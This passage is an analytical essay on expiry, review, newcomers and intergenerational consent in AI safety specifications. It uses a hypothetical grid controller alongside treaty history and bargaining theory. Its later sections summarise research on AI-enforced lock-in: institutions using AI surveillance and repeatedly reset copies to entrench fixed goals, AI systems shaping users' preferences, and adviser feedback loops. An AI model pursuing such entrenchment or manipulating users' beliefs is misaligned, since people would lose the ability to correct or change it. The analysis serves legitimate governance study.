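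The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany triggered it seven weeks earlier, on 28 August. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed inspections and talks, but the two sides did not agree, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

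Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back and consider the whole arrangement over as of October 2025, so the parties disagree about which rules apply. The talks have not recovered. In May 2026 American and Iranian diplomats were arguing over Iran's nuclear programme and US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

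If the grid's hospitals had a right to restore stricter limits, and that right had an end date, they would have the same reason to use it shortly before it expired. Software would also have to check whether they had used it validly. It can test whether a certificate is missing, but not whether the operator's conduct amounts to "significant non-performance", so the parties would need either a trigger that software can test or a person whose decision it accepts.

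### Reviews without a deadline

A *periodic review* requires the parties to meet and examine an agreement, but the agreement continues whatever they decide. The NPT's parties have held eleven such conferences, one roughly every five years. Only three of the first five produced a substantive final declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Jiji Press reports in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) that the last agreed document dates from 2010.

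The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed mainly over a sentence about Iran. Negotiators had already weakened the draft, even removing a direct call for talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and concludes that these reviews should not focus on such issues. The divisions remained six months later, as Khotcholava (2026) describes in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026* conference.

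None of the eleven reviews has amended the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every member of the governing board of the UN's nuclear agency. Most of the parties must then ratify it. The reviews have produced political promises, notably in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The 1995 bargain was made at the only conference that also had to decide how long to extend the treaty, which suggests that the deadline helped. It can't have been the only cause, since negotiations on the test ban had begun the year before.

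The Montreal Protocol's scientific reviews, which go to governments that can tighten limits by vote, have been followed by much more revision. This is weak evidence about reviews in general, because it compares only two treaties on very different subjects. But a scheduled meeting seems unlikely to lead to revision if the people attending have neither new evidence nor the power to act on it.

### What the controller does when the agreement lapses

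When a treaty lapses, governments decide what to do next. Experts told Reuters that the United States and Russia might each deploy hundreds of extra warheads within a couple of years, which leaves some time to negotiate. An AI power-grid controller would follow its post-expiry instructions as soon as its specification expired, so the parties have to write those instructions beforehand.

The table gives invented values for four possibilities, on the same scale as before. The present rule is worth 6 and 2, and the new one 4 and 5.

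| At expiry | Operator | Hospitals | Rules both prefer to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stops | −10 | −20 | Present or new |
| The old limits stay in force | 6 | 2 | None |
| The controller runs without limits | 7 | −10 | None |
| A backup with large reserves takes over | 1 | 3 | New only |

Stopping puts pressure on both sides, and it could suit an AI developer, which can safely pause training. On the grid, stopping would cause the blackout that the agreement exists to prevent. With these figures, the expected total is 9 − 39p, where p is the chance that talks fail, so the deadline is worthwhile only if talks fail less than one time in 39. The hospitals would also fear failure more than the operator would, so they would probably give way and renew the old rule.

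Keeping the old limits is much safer for patients, provided the world model is still accurate. But then the specification never really expires. The operator receives its 6 whether or not it negotiates, so it blocks the new rule as before. The old limits would also let a dangerous controller keep running after a discovery like the flood plain.

Running without limits repeats the outcome of New START. The operator prefers the lapse to either rule because it saves the cost of the reserves, so it has no reason to agree to anything. The harm could also come sooner than between states, because a controller designed to minimise cost might release the reserves within minutes. The parties should rule this option out.

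The backup is the most promising, if the parties can choose it well. It gives the hospitals 3, so they won't accept a renewal worth 2, and it gives the operator only 1, so the operator will accept a new rule worth 4. The new rule is the only one that both prefer to the backup. Failure also does less harm. The expected total is 9 − 5p, so the deadline is worthwhile as long as talks fail less than one time in five. But the parties have to design the backup years before they know what the later rules will be worth. If it gave the hospitals 6 instead of 3, they would be happy to let the talks fail. Engineers also have to keep the backup's certificate up to date, or the grid will switch to a controller whose proof relies on an old world model.

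More frequent expiry dates increase the risk that an agreement will lapse. If talks fail 5 per cent of the time, an agreement that expires every year has a 23 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in five years, compared with 5 per cent for a single five-year term. The parties also need to finish negotiating well before the expiry date. If a new proof takes three months and the switchover takes another month, a term ending on 31 December requires them to settle the text by the end of August and puts the switchover in winter. A term ending on 30 April would give them until the end of December and put the switchover in spring, when demand is lower. The controller will also need a clock that no party can secretly set back.

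### Review duties in AI rules

The main AI laws now in force rely on reviews rather than expiry dates. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also report on several parts of the Act, including how well its supervision works, by 2 August 2028, and on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then repeat both reports every four years. The yearly assessments do not appear to have led to changes in either list so far.

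After these reviews, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but adding a banned practice requires a new law.

One part of the Act does expire. The Commission's power to adjust certain rules, including the training threshold for the most powerful models, lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. A deadlock would therefore leave the power in place, so the deadline puts little pressure on anyone content with that power.

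The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter promise to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. They must record what they changed and why. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months. The EU's AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage revision of the code itself "as appropriate", without setting a date.

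California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as which models count as frontier models. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature is not required to adopt them.

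A developer under either regime can complete its yearly review, change nothing and carry on. The grid's parties could agree that if the operator missed a yearly review, the controller would switch to its certified backup until the review was complete.

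## Newcomers and later generations: who is bound by a bargain they did not make

When an agreement comes up for review or expires, its parties at that time decide what happens next, but many people live under it without ever becoming parties. The care homes that connected to the grid after the signing can at least ask to join, which is impossible for patients who haven't been born yet.

### When the care homes want what the hospitals want

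Suppose the grid controller saves a fixed sum each year, and count that sum as one unit. The hospitals want to spend it on extra reserves, and the operator wants to keep it. Each side's benefit is proportional to the money it gets, and both get nothing without an agreement, so they settle on half each. Then the care homes join on the same power lines as the hospitals. Every dollar of reserves now protects the hospitals and the care homes equally, but the yearly sum stays the same.

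Two standard rules for dividing gains give different answers. The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. If x is the share spent on reserves, the product before the care homes arrive is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. After they arrive, the product is x²(1 − x), because the hospitals and the care homes each gain x, and this is largest at x = 2/3. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Each party could gain at most the whole unit, so each gets half, with or without the care homes.

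| | Hospitals | Operator | Care homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the care homes join | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Afterwards, Nash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Afterwards, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the Nash solution, the hospitals gain and the operator loses when the newcomer joins. If nine care homes signed separately, the operator's share would fall to 1/11. The hospitals would therefore have a reason to recruit allies or to sign as several parties.

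William Thomson's *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) sets out a condition now known as *population monotonicity*: when a claimant arrives and resources don't grow, no original party should gain. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) explains this as solidarity. Once everyone accepts that the newcomer's claims are as legitimate as their own, nobody should profit while others make sacrifices. Thomson proved that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets this condition along with four more familiar ones. Those four require the rule to waste nothing, ignore the parties' names, give the same result whatever units each party uses to measure its benefit, and change the result only slightly when the problem changes slightly.

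Population monotonicity causes a problem when the original parties control admission. None of them can gain from a newcomer, so they have no selfish reason to let one in. Under the Nash solution, by contrast, the hospitals would have backed the care homes' admission. A grid agreement that adopted population monotonicity would need a separate rule on who is entitled to join, for instance anyone whose patients the controller could cut off.

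The condition also applies only to newcomers who bring no resources of their own. *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population* (Thomson, 2009) presents fixed resources as a special case worth studying and allows for new parties who add to them. If the care homes arrived with their own batteries, everyone might gain and nobody would have grounds to object.

### When part of the group bargains again

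A rival condition, which Thomson (2020) calls *consistency* in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, favours the Nash solution. Suppose some parties leave with the benefits a bargaining rule gave them, and the others apply the same rule to what remains. If the rule is consistent, those who stay get the same benefits as before.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails this test in the grid example. If the care homes are guaranteed their half, spending on reserves can't fall below 1/2. When the other two bargain again, the hospitals could still get the whole unit, but the operator could get at most half. The solution gives both the same fraction of their best outcome, so the hospitals now get 2/3 and the operator 1/3, instead of the half each had agreed to. The Nash solution passes. If the care homes are guaranteed 2/3, spending on reserves can't fall below 2/3, and within that range the product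 x(1 − x) is largest at 2/3, so the agreement stays the same.

Terje Lensberg proved in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (1985) that the Nash solution is the only rule that is consistent, wastes nothing, and ignores names and units. He published the result in a journal in 1988. Thomson's theorem also requires a rule to waste nothing and ignore names and units, so no rule with these three properties can be both population monotonic and consistent.

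Lensberg's theorem also answers an old complaint about Nash's derivation. Nash assumed that removing options nobody would have chosen can't change the outcome. Critics replied that it can, because a party that loses its most favourable options may also lose bargaining strength. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989) explains that consistency can replace Nash's assumption.

Lensberg gives a practical reason to want consistency in public services. He imagines electricity companies, universities and airlines that each try to treat their own customers fairly. If their shared idea of fairness isn't consistent, an allocation that is fair to society as a whole will look unfair to at least one of them, which will want to change it. An amendable safety agreement has a similar weakness, since any two parties might reopen their part of it.

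The US House of Representatives once used an inconsistent rule to divide seats among the states. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, it received five seats, and the House grew by five to make room for them. Yet recalculating every state's share by the same rule would have moved a seat between two existing states, from New York to Maine.

The hospitals' gain is not obviously unfair. Reserves now protect more people, so spending more on them is reasonable, and the hospitals benefit only because they share the power lines. This argument is stronger if the newcomers are badly off. Suppose each dollar of reserves helps the care homes half as much as it helps the hospitals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still spends half the unit on reserves, which gives the care homes a benefit of 1/4. The *leximin* rule, which helps the worst-off party first, would spend 2/3, giving the hospitals 2/3 and the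 other two 1/3 each. Leximin is consistent, as Lensberg shows, but it breaks population monotonicity here. Still, it would be odd to refuse the care homes better protection because the hospitals would benefit too. Unlike the other two rules, though, leximin requires somebody to compare a care home's safety with an operator's profit on a single scale.

### Joining on existing terms or reopening the bargain

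These theories assume that everyone starts from scratch with equal standing. In practice, the original parties usually have an agreement in force and would like to keep it. They could let a newcomer join on the existing terms, which is quick and avoids reopening anything else. But the grid's terms mention only hospitals, so signing them would not protect the care homes. The alternative is to reopen the bargain, which would let the care homes ask for protection but also let everyone else ask for concessions.

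An applicant to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree on common rules for trade, must both bring its policies into line with the existing rules and negotiate how far it will open its markets. A working party of members handles each application, and the process ends when the members and the applicant accept the terms. Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement lets a government join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", as quoted on the American government's *WTO Accessions* page. A WTO database lists 38 members that have joined this way.

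When China joined the WTO in 2001, its accession protocol bound it to the WTO agreement with every amendment already in force, and the protocol itself became part of the agreement. The protocol added duties that the general rules did not impose, on matters such as transparency and judicial review. It also let other members depart from the standard rules in their dealings with China, for example by using special safeguards against its exports. Founding members never had to go through this accession procedure, though defenders of such terms argue that they don't create a second class of membership because every applicant negotiates its own. An applicant also has more to lose from a refusal than most members do, which gives members the kind of leverage that hold-up depends on.

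Extra terms can also have an unclear relation to the existing text. China's protocol didn't specify how its additional obligations related to the general rules, and governments later disputed whether the usual exceptions applied to its promises about export duties. Trade can continue while lawyers argue about such a question for years, but a certificate checker can't run until the question is settled. If the hospitals' clause has an exception for extreme storms, the care homes' clause has to state whether the same exception applies to them.

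Tailored terms did not satisfy all the existing members either. In *WTO Reform and China*, Gao describes how some of them later sought new rules because they believed the old ones were inadequate for China's economic system. He argues that most of the problems they complained of were older than China's membership. If so, these members had a chance to deal with them at the accession talks.

For the grid, it seems best to leave the existing clauses in force and negotiate a separate clause for each newcomer, with a minimum level of protection during the talks. Otherwise the operator could wait, since the care homes are the ones at risk. The minimum gives the operator a reason to finish negotiating if it wants anything from the care homes in return. The controller must already be able to achieve this minimum, because the verifier has to certify it together with the hospitals' ceiling.

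### Jefferson's nineteen years

A newcomer can bargain on arrival, but people born under an agreement find it already in force. Thomas Jefferson thought such an agreement could not bind them for long. In a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property without using it up.

His argument starts with a single landowner. When the owner dies, his land reverts to society, and his heir receives it only because society's laws give it to him. The owner therefore had no natural right to burden the land with debts. If he had, he could have spent the income of several generations in advance. A society's laws may still require an heir to pay his father's debts. But when a whole generation is replaced by the next, no higher authority exists to impose such a law, so the two generations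 relate to each other as independent nations do.

Jefferson then used a French mortality table to calculate the length of a generation. In a society with 23,994 births a year, the table implied a steady population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 were over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have consented would be dead. He concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt it would not repay within 19 years, and that every constitution and law "naturally expires" after the same time.

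One of Jefferson's examples is a loan from Genoa to the France of Louis XV. The lenders ask for no interest for 19 years, then 12⅝ per cent a year forever. This is roughly equivalent to a 5 per cent loan on which the interest compounds unpaid for 19 years. The debt would grow to about 2.53 times the original sum, and 5 per cent of that is about 12.6 per cent of the original. The king's generation spends the money on food and drink and leaves its successors only the interest to pay, but Jefferson thought those successors would owe nothing.

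He also anticipated the reply that later people can repeal any law they dislike. The power to repeal, he answered, would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". But people can't easily assemble, they are unequally represented, factions capture the councils, and bribery corrupts them. A machine-enforced agreement would be even harder to change, because the majority would also need the signing keys and a new certificate.

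The comparison with independent nations is the weakest step. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* objects that it almost presupposes the conclusion, since calling generations separate nations already denies that one may legislate for another. Real generations also overlap. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes must live under it for 19 years without having voted on it, while someone who helped pass it may be only 40 when it lapses. The calculation works even less well for the grid. Most hospital patients stay for days or weeks, so half of those present at the signing would leave within a month, and nobody could run a power network on agreements that expire every month.

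### Madison's objections

James Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs". He raised different objections to applying it to constitutions, to binding promises such as debts, and to ordinary laws.

On debts, Madison argued that the living inherit land the dead have improved, and that those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also pay for things that mainly benefit later people. The United States had borrowed to win its independence, and Madison thought this debt was far larger than the generation that borrowed the money would have taken on for itself alone. His test was whether the debts passed on exceeded the benefits that came with them.

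Suppose the grid's parties want a flood wall around the two power lines. It costs $40 million, lasts 40 years and is worth $1.5 million a year to the network's users, or $60 million in total. Ignoring interest, users could pay $1 million a year for 40 years and gain $500,000 each year. Under Jefferson's limit, the users of the first 19 years would have to repay the whole $40 million for $28.5 million of protection, so they would not build the wall. Borrowing $40 million to cut this year's electricity bills would fail Madison's test, because later users would get nothing for their payments.

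He objected to letting ordinary laws expire because most property rights depend on them. As the expiry date approached, nobody would know which rights would survive, so property would lose value and people would stop investing in it. On the grid, a $10 million upgrade that saves $1.25 million a year takes eight years to pay for itself. If the whole agreement lapsed after 19 years and nobody could count on its renewal, the operator would make no such upgrade after year 11. Expiry could also set off a struggle between those who wanted to revive the old rights and those who wanted to redesign them.

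Madison feared that constantly revising a constitution would create harmful factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. He also feared an *interregnum*, a period with no valid government. For an AI specification, the equivalent danger depends on what happens when the specification expires, and a certified backup controller would deal with much of it.

Madison's most searching argument concerns consent. Jefferson let a majority of the living bind the rest, but Madison could find no law of nature that gives majorities this power. He argued that it comes from an agreement to accept majority rule, which in strict theory everyone must accept. Young people who come of age have not expressly done so. Either society assumes their *tacit consent* as long as they don't object, or it has to pass every law again unanimously each time somebody turns 21. Jefferson's majority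 rule therefore depends on tacit consent, which he wanted to do without.

The argument shows that some tacit consent is unavoidable, but not that silence always counts as consent. Silence is better evidence of consent if people know the terms, can object without undue hardship, and have some prospect of changing something by objecting. Patients who have never heard of the blackout ceiling meet none of these conditions. If the software ignored all dissent, their silence would be even weaker evidence.

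Madison and Jefferson agreed more than their letters first suggest. Madison ended by hoping that the nation would keep Jefferson's principle in view as a curb on unjust burdens. Jefferson, in an 1816 letter in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, asked that the constitution provide an opportunity for "periodical repairs" every 19 or 20 years. The old constitution would then stay in force if nobody agreed on a new one. This avoids the interregnum but gives up the automatic expiry that Jefferson had once preferred to a power of repeal.

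### Binding successors for their own good

In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman defends Madison's argument about improvements and applies it to the American constitution, as an improvement that puts those who benefit from it in debt to the dead. An obvious reply is that people don't normally owe anything for benefits they never requested, especially when the giver also decides what is owed. A later hospital board could value the certified controller it inherited and still think the ceiling is wrong.

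Other writers defend *precommitment*, in which people restrict their own later choices. The standard image is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster explored the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but acknowledged in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. Jeremy Waldron also objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that Ulysses knew the song would cloud his judgement, whereas citizens who want to change a constitutional right may disagree with its authors after careful thought.

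Stephen Holmes gives a better reason for binding successors in his 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy. Some fixed rules give later people abilities they would otherwise lack, much as grammar lets people speak to each other. A generation that inherits a working voting procedure can use it at once to change other things. This argument supports handing down the grid's amendment rule, with its signatories and thresholds. It gives much less support to fixing the blackout ceiling, because a number doesn't help anyone make decisions. But an inherited unanimity rule is also a procedure, and it would protect the ceiling almost as well as a ban on changing it.

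### Speaking for people who are not there yet

In the bargaining models, every party can block an outcome by refusing to agree. People who don't exist yet can't refuse, offer payment, or inspect the world model. If the present parties wear out the batteries early to save money, none of them loses by it. Successors can sometimes retaliate by defaulting on a debt or withdrawing from a treaty, and lenders and governments who foresee this may moderate their terms. Machine enforcement would remove much of that protection.

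One remedy is to appoint somebody to speak for them. Since 2015, Welsh law has provided for a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. The grid's parties could go further and give such a representative a vote on any change that lasts more than, say, ten years.

The main objection to appointing a representative for future people is that they can neither instruct that representative nor dismiss one who gets their interests wrong. Two representatives could sincerely disagree about whether people in 2070 would prefer cheaper power or safer hospitals, and both would be guessing. Present-day politicians, however, can get rid of a representative who obstructs them. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006 and then didn't appoint a successor.

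A narrower mandate would reduce the guesswork. The representative could apply Madison's test, checking whether an amendment passes on more burdens than benefits, and leave later parties to decide what they want. For the grid, that would mean auditing things like battery wear, debt and the age of the certificates. This would still take judgement, because somebody has to decide how much a safe hospital decades from now is worth.

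Present choices also help determine who the later people will be. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the parties put their reserves in the north, families and businesses may move there, different couples will meet, and after two generations the region will contain people who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose the reserves later prove inadequate and some of those people die in a blackout. It is hard to claim that the decision left them worse off, because they would never have been born under any other decision.

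This matters for how the parties write a specification. Dalrymple's illustrative formula counts people who are harmed with the AI controller in charge but would have escaped harm if it did nothing. For someone born only because of the controller, it is unclear whether they would have escaped harm if it did nothing. If the world model treats people who never existed as unharmed, the formula counts their injuries against the controller, but if it leaves them out of the set V, the formula ignores their injuries. The grid's absolute ceiling avoids the problem because it limits the chance of a long blackout for whoever is in the hospitals at the time.

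## Permanent enforcement by advanced AI: the risk of lock-in

Jefferson complained that people could not easily repeal the laws they inherited, but sooner or later most societies have managed it. Police officers, soldiers and judges have to enforce an old law, and each new generation of them may refuse. A sufficiently capable AI system could take over this work and continue long after everyone who wrote the law had died. The result could be *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer change an arrangement, even if most of those affected want to.

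Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that lock-in is possible. Their paper, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

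### How much difference enforcement makes

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody overturns an arrangement. Its half-life is about 69 years, since 0.99⁶⁹ is almost exactly one half. If AI enforcement cuts the yearly chance to 0.001 per cent, the half-life rises to about 69,000 years, which is several times longer than people have been farming.

Nobody knows the yearly risk that such an arrangement would end, and this uncertainty makes it more likely to last a long time than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.001 per cent. The average is about 0.9 per cent, which would give the arrangement roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. The true chance is almost 10 per cent, because the arrangement will almost certainly survive if enforcement works well enough to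 keep the risk at 0.001 per cent. A sceptic who gives the argument only a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore still has a reason to be careful.

A government could stay in power permanently even if its risk of losing power isn't low at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 20 per cent chance of losing power in the first period and that chance halves each period, it has about a 65 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 20 per cent, only about one such government in nine survives ten periods.

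### Testing the premises

The argument that lock-in is possible begins with how to store the founders' intentions. Written laws leave gaps, so Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds, such as an AI system that has discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. A formal safety specification is much simpler to store because it is a short text that a computer can copy exactly.

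Copies can also correct one another. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a given year, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 1 in 100 million. A shared flaw would raise the risk, as with the power lines and the signing keys. Still, accidental errors seem unlikely to end such an institution.

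It is harder to ensure that the AI keeps applying the stored rule as its authors intended. Suppose the grid's specification defines a hospital as a building with at least 50 beds. In forty years, most seriously ill patients might be at home on ventilators, and the unchanged text would no longer protect the people it was written for. An AI interpreter could extend the rule to those patients, but it would first have to learn how the world had changed, and its goals might change as it learned.

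The economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and that old software tends to rot. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could keep resetting its AI systems to a tested state. For important decisions, it could load several copies of the original, brief each one differently and compare their answers. If some line of thought still caused trouble, the institution could forbid it, or even stop technological progress. These measures would keep a rule stable whether or not it still made sense. That kind of stability can be dangerous, as it would be in a grid controller that rejected every correction to its world model.

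All this assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend. They can't yet do this reliably, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the problem is unsolved, but they think a powerful institution could solve an easier version of it, because it would need only human-level systems and could spend a lot of time and money testing them.

The last premise is that the institution could resist its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one with uncontested military and economic power and with AI systems watching anyone who might threaten it. In 2022, renting computing power that they thought probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. They cite estimates that computing becomes between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, so by 2032 the figure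 might be between $290 and $15,000. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough.

They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid and those about keeping AI systems faithful less certain. Others are more doubtful. Holden Karnofsky (2021), who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

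The grid agreement does not meet the last premise, because its controller has no army and a parliament could order engineers to disconnect it. But dependence could protect a bad specification even without surveillance. If nobody remembered how to run the network by hand, disconnecting the controller might cause the blackout that the specification was meant to prevent.

### How a specification could become permanent

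An agreement between ordinary organisations could become permanent in less dramatic ways. Its founders might deliberately write an *unamendable clause*, though everyone could at least read it before signing. Such a clause might prevent the grid's blackout ceiling from ever being set above 2 in 10,000. If better backup generators later made 3 in 10,000 harmless, even the hospitals could not get the ceiling raised to that level.

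A veto can also cause lock-in without anyone intending it, although a payment, an expiry date or new management could still end the deadlock. The risk is greater if one party has seized control of the amendment process and can give itself a permanent veto.

The parties could also lose the ability to amend the agreement by accident. Suppose each of five signatories has a 1 per cent chance every year of permanently losing its signing key, and the agreement has no way to replace it. If an amendment needs all five signatures, there is a 63 per cent chance that nobody can amend the agreement after 20 years. If it needs three, the chance is about 4.5 per cent. The parties can prevent most of this risk by testing the keys every year and letting the remaining signatories replace a lost one after a period of notice.

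In all these cases, people want a change and can't get it. An AI system could instead influence its users so that they never want one. This also counts as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, which says an event locks in a feature of the future if it greatly reduces uncertainty about how that feature will turn out, whether or not anybody can still change it.

### When an AI adviser learns from the people it advises

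*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how an AI adviser and its users could become fixed on a false belief without anyone intending it. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors, and combines the results with the AI's opinion. The AI bases that opinion on what the users believe, but the users treat it as independent evidence.

The result depends on the number of users multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving another's opinion as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in both directions, the product is 0.81. Each time an opinion passes to the AI and back, it loses weight, so new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. With a trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21. Old opinions then gain 21 per cent in weight on each round trip and soon outweigh the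 new measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that whenever the product exceeds 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however many measurements it makes.

A trust of only 0.11 is enough to push the product above 1 because the AI in this model adds its users' opinions together as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge could break the loop.

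They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with views taken from an online debating forum on four subjects, including population decline. In every case, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same model played every part and nobody received new evidence, so the simulation can't show how real people would behave.

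Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages fell over time for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

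Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since something else could have changed at about the same time. Less varied messages don't show that the users believed anything false, or that they could no longer change their minds. The grid's parties should therefore be cautious but not alarmed. If all three asked the same AI system whether the blackout ceiling was still right, and its developer had trained it on their past answers, their agreement would be poor evidence that it was. They should consult separate advisers and look at the original measurements.

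MacAskill describes a more deliberate version, in which most beings in a future society might be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences. A dictator would not need to suppress dissent in a population designed to approve of him. An amendment rule would offer no protection, because nobody would want to use it.

### Constitutions enforced by people

Constitutions show how long basic rules last when people have to enforce them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by the same scholars, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed. If the risk were constant, this would mean a 3.6 per cent chance of replacement each year.

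Flexibility seems to help constitutions last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* names it as one of three features that can prolong a constitution's life, along with specific drafting and the inclusion of different groups. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Norway's was then 200 years old, and Ginsburg and Melton attributed its longevity mostly to how easily Norwegians could change it.

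It is hard to know whether being easy to amend helps a constitution last. A peaceful country with cooperative parties may find it easy both to amend its constitution and to keep it. Constitutions that survive also have more time to be amended, so measuring flexibility by the number of amendments can make old ones look flexible. Measuring it by the formal requirements for amendment can also mislead, because political custom affects how hard amendment is in practice. The American constitution is hard to amend, but it has been in force since 1789, partly because judges have reinterpreted it.

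If rigidity does shorten a constitution's life, it is probably because people who can't amend a text eventually replace or ignore it. If machines enforced an agreement, people might be unable to do either. Rigidity could then make the agreement last longer, so the history of constitutions is a poor guide to how long a mistake in it would last.

Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and has done so more than 60 times. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. This ban was a response to the events of 1933, when Hitler obtained his dictatorial powers through a law passed by the two-thirds majority needed to amend the previous constitution.

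These principles are broad enough for judges to adapt. In 1970, the Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the authorities secretly monitor post and telephone calls without court review, although three judges thought it violated Article 79(3). Article 146 also lets the German people replace the Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt. A certificate checker can't adapt a clause by interpreting it, so a mistake in an unamendable numerical limit would be harder to work around.

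### Reasons to want permanence

Article 79(3) exists because a majority can use an amendment rule against a minority. On the grid, a permanent minimum protection for the care homes would hold even if every other party voted to remove it.

Permanence can also help rivals make promises. Suppose two states could share benefits of 10 a year equally, but both know that in ten years one of them will be strong enough to demand 8. Over 30 years, the weaker state would receive 10 × 5 + 20 × 2 = 90. If a confrontation now would leave each with 3.5 a year, or 105 in total, the weaker state would prefer confrontation. If an AI system that neither could alter enforced the equal split, each would get 150 instead of 105, so both would sign. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. MacAskill adds that they would need to verify that all military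 and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. A 30-year promise is enough here, but states that care about later decades would want a longer one.

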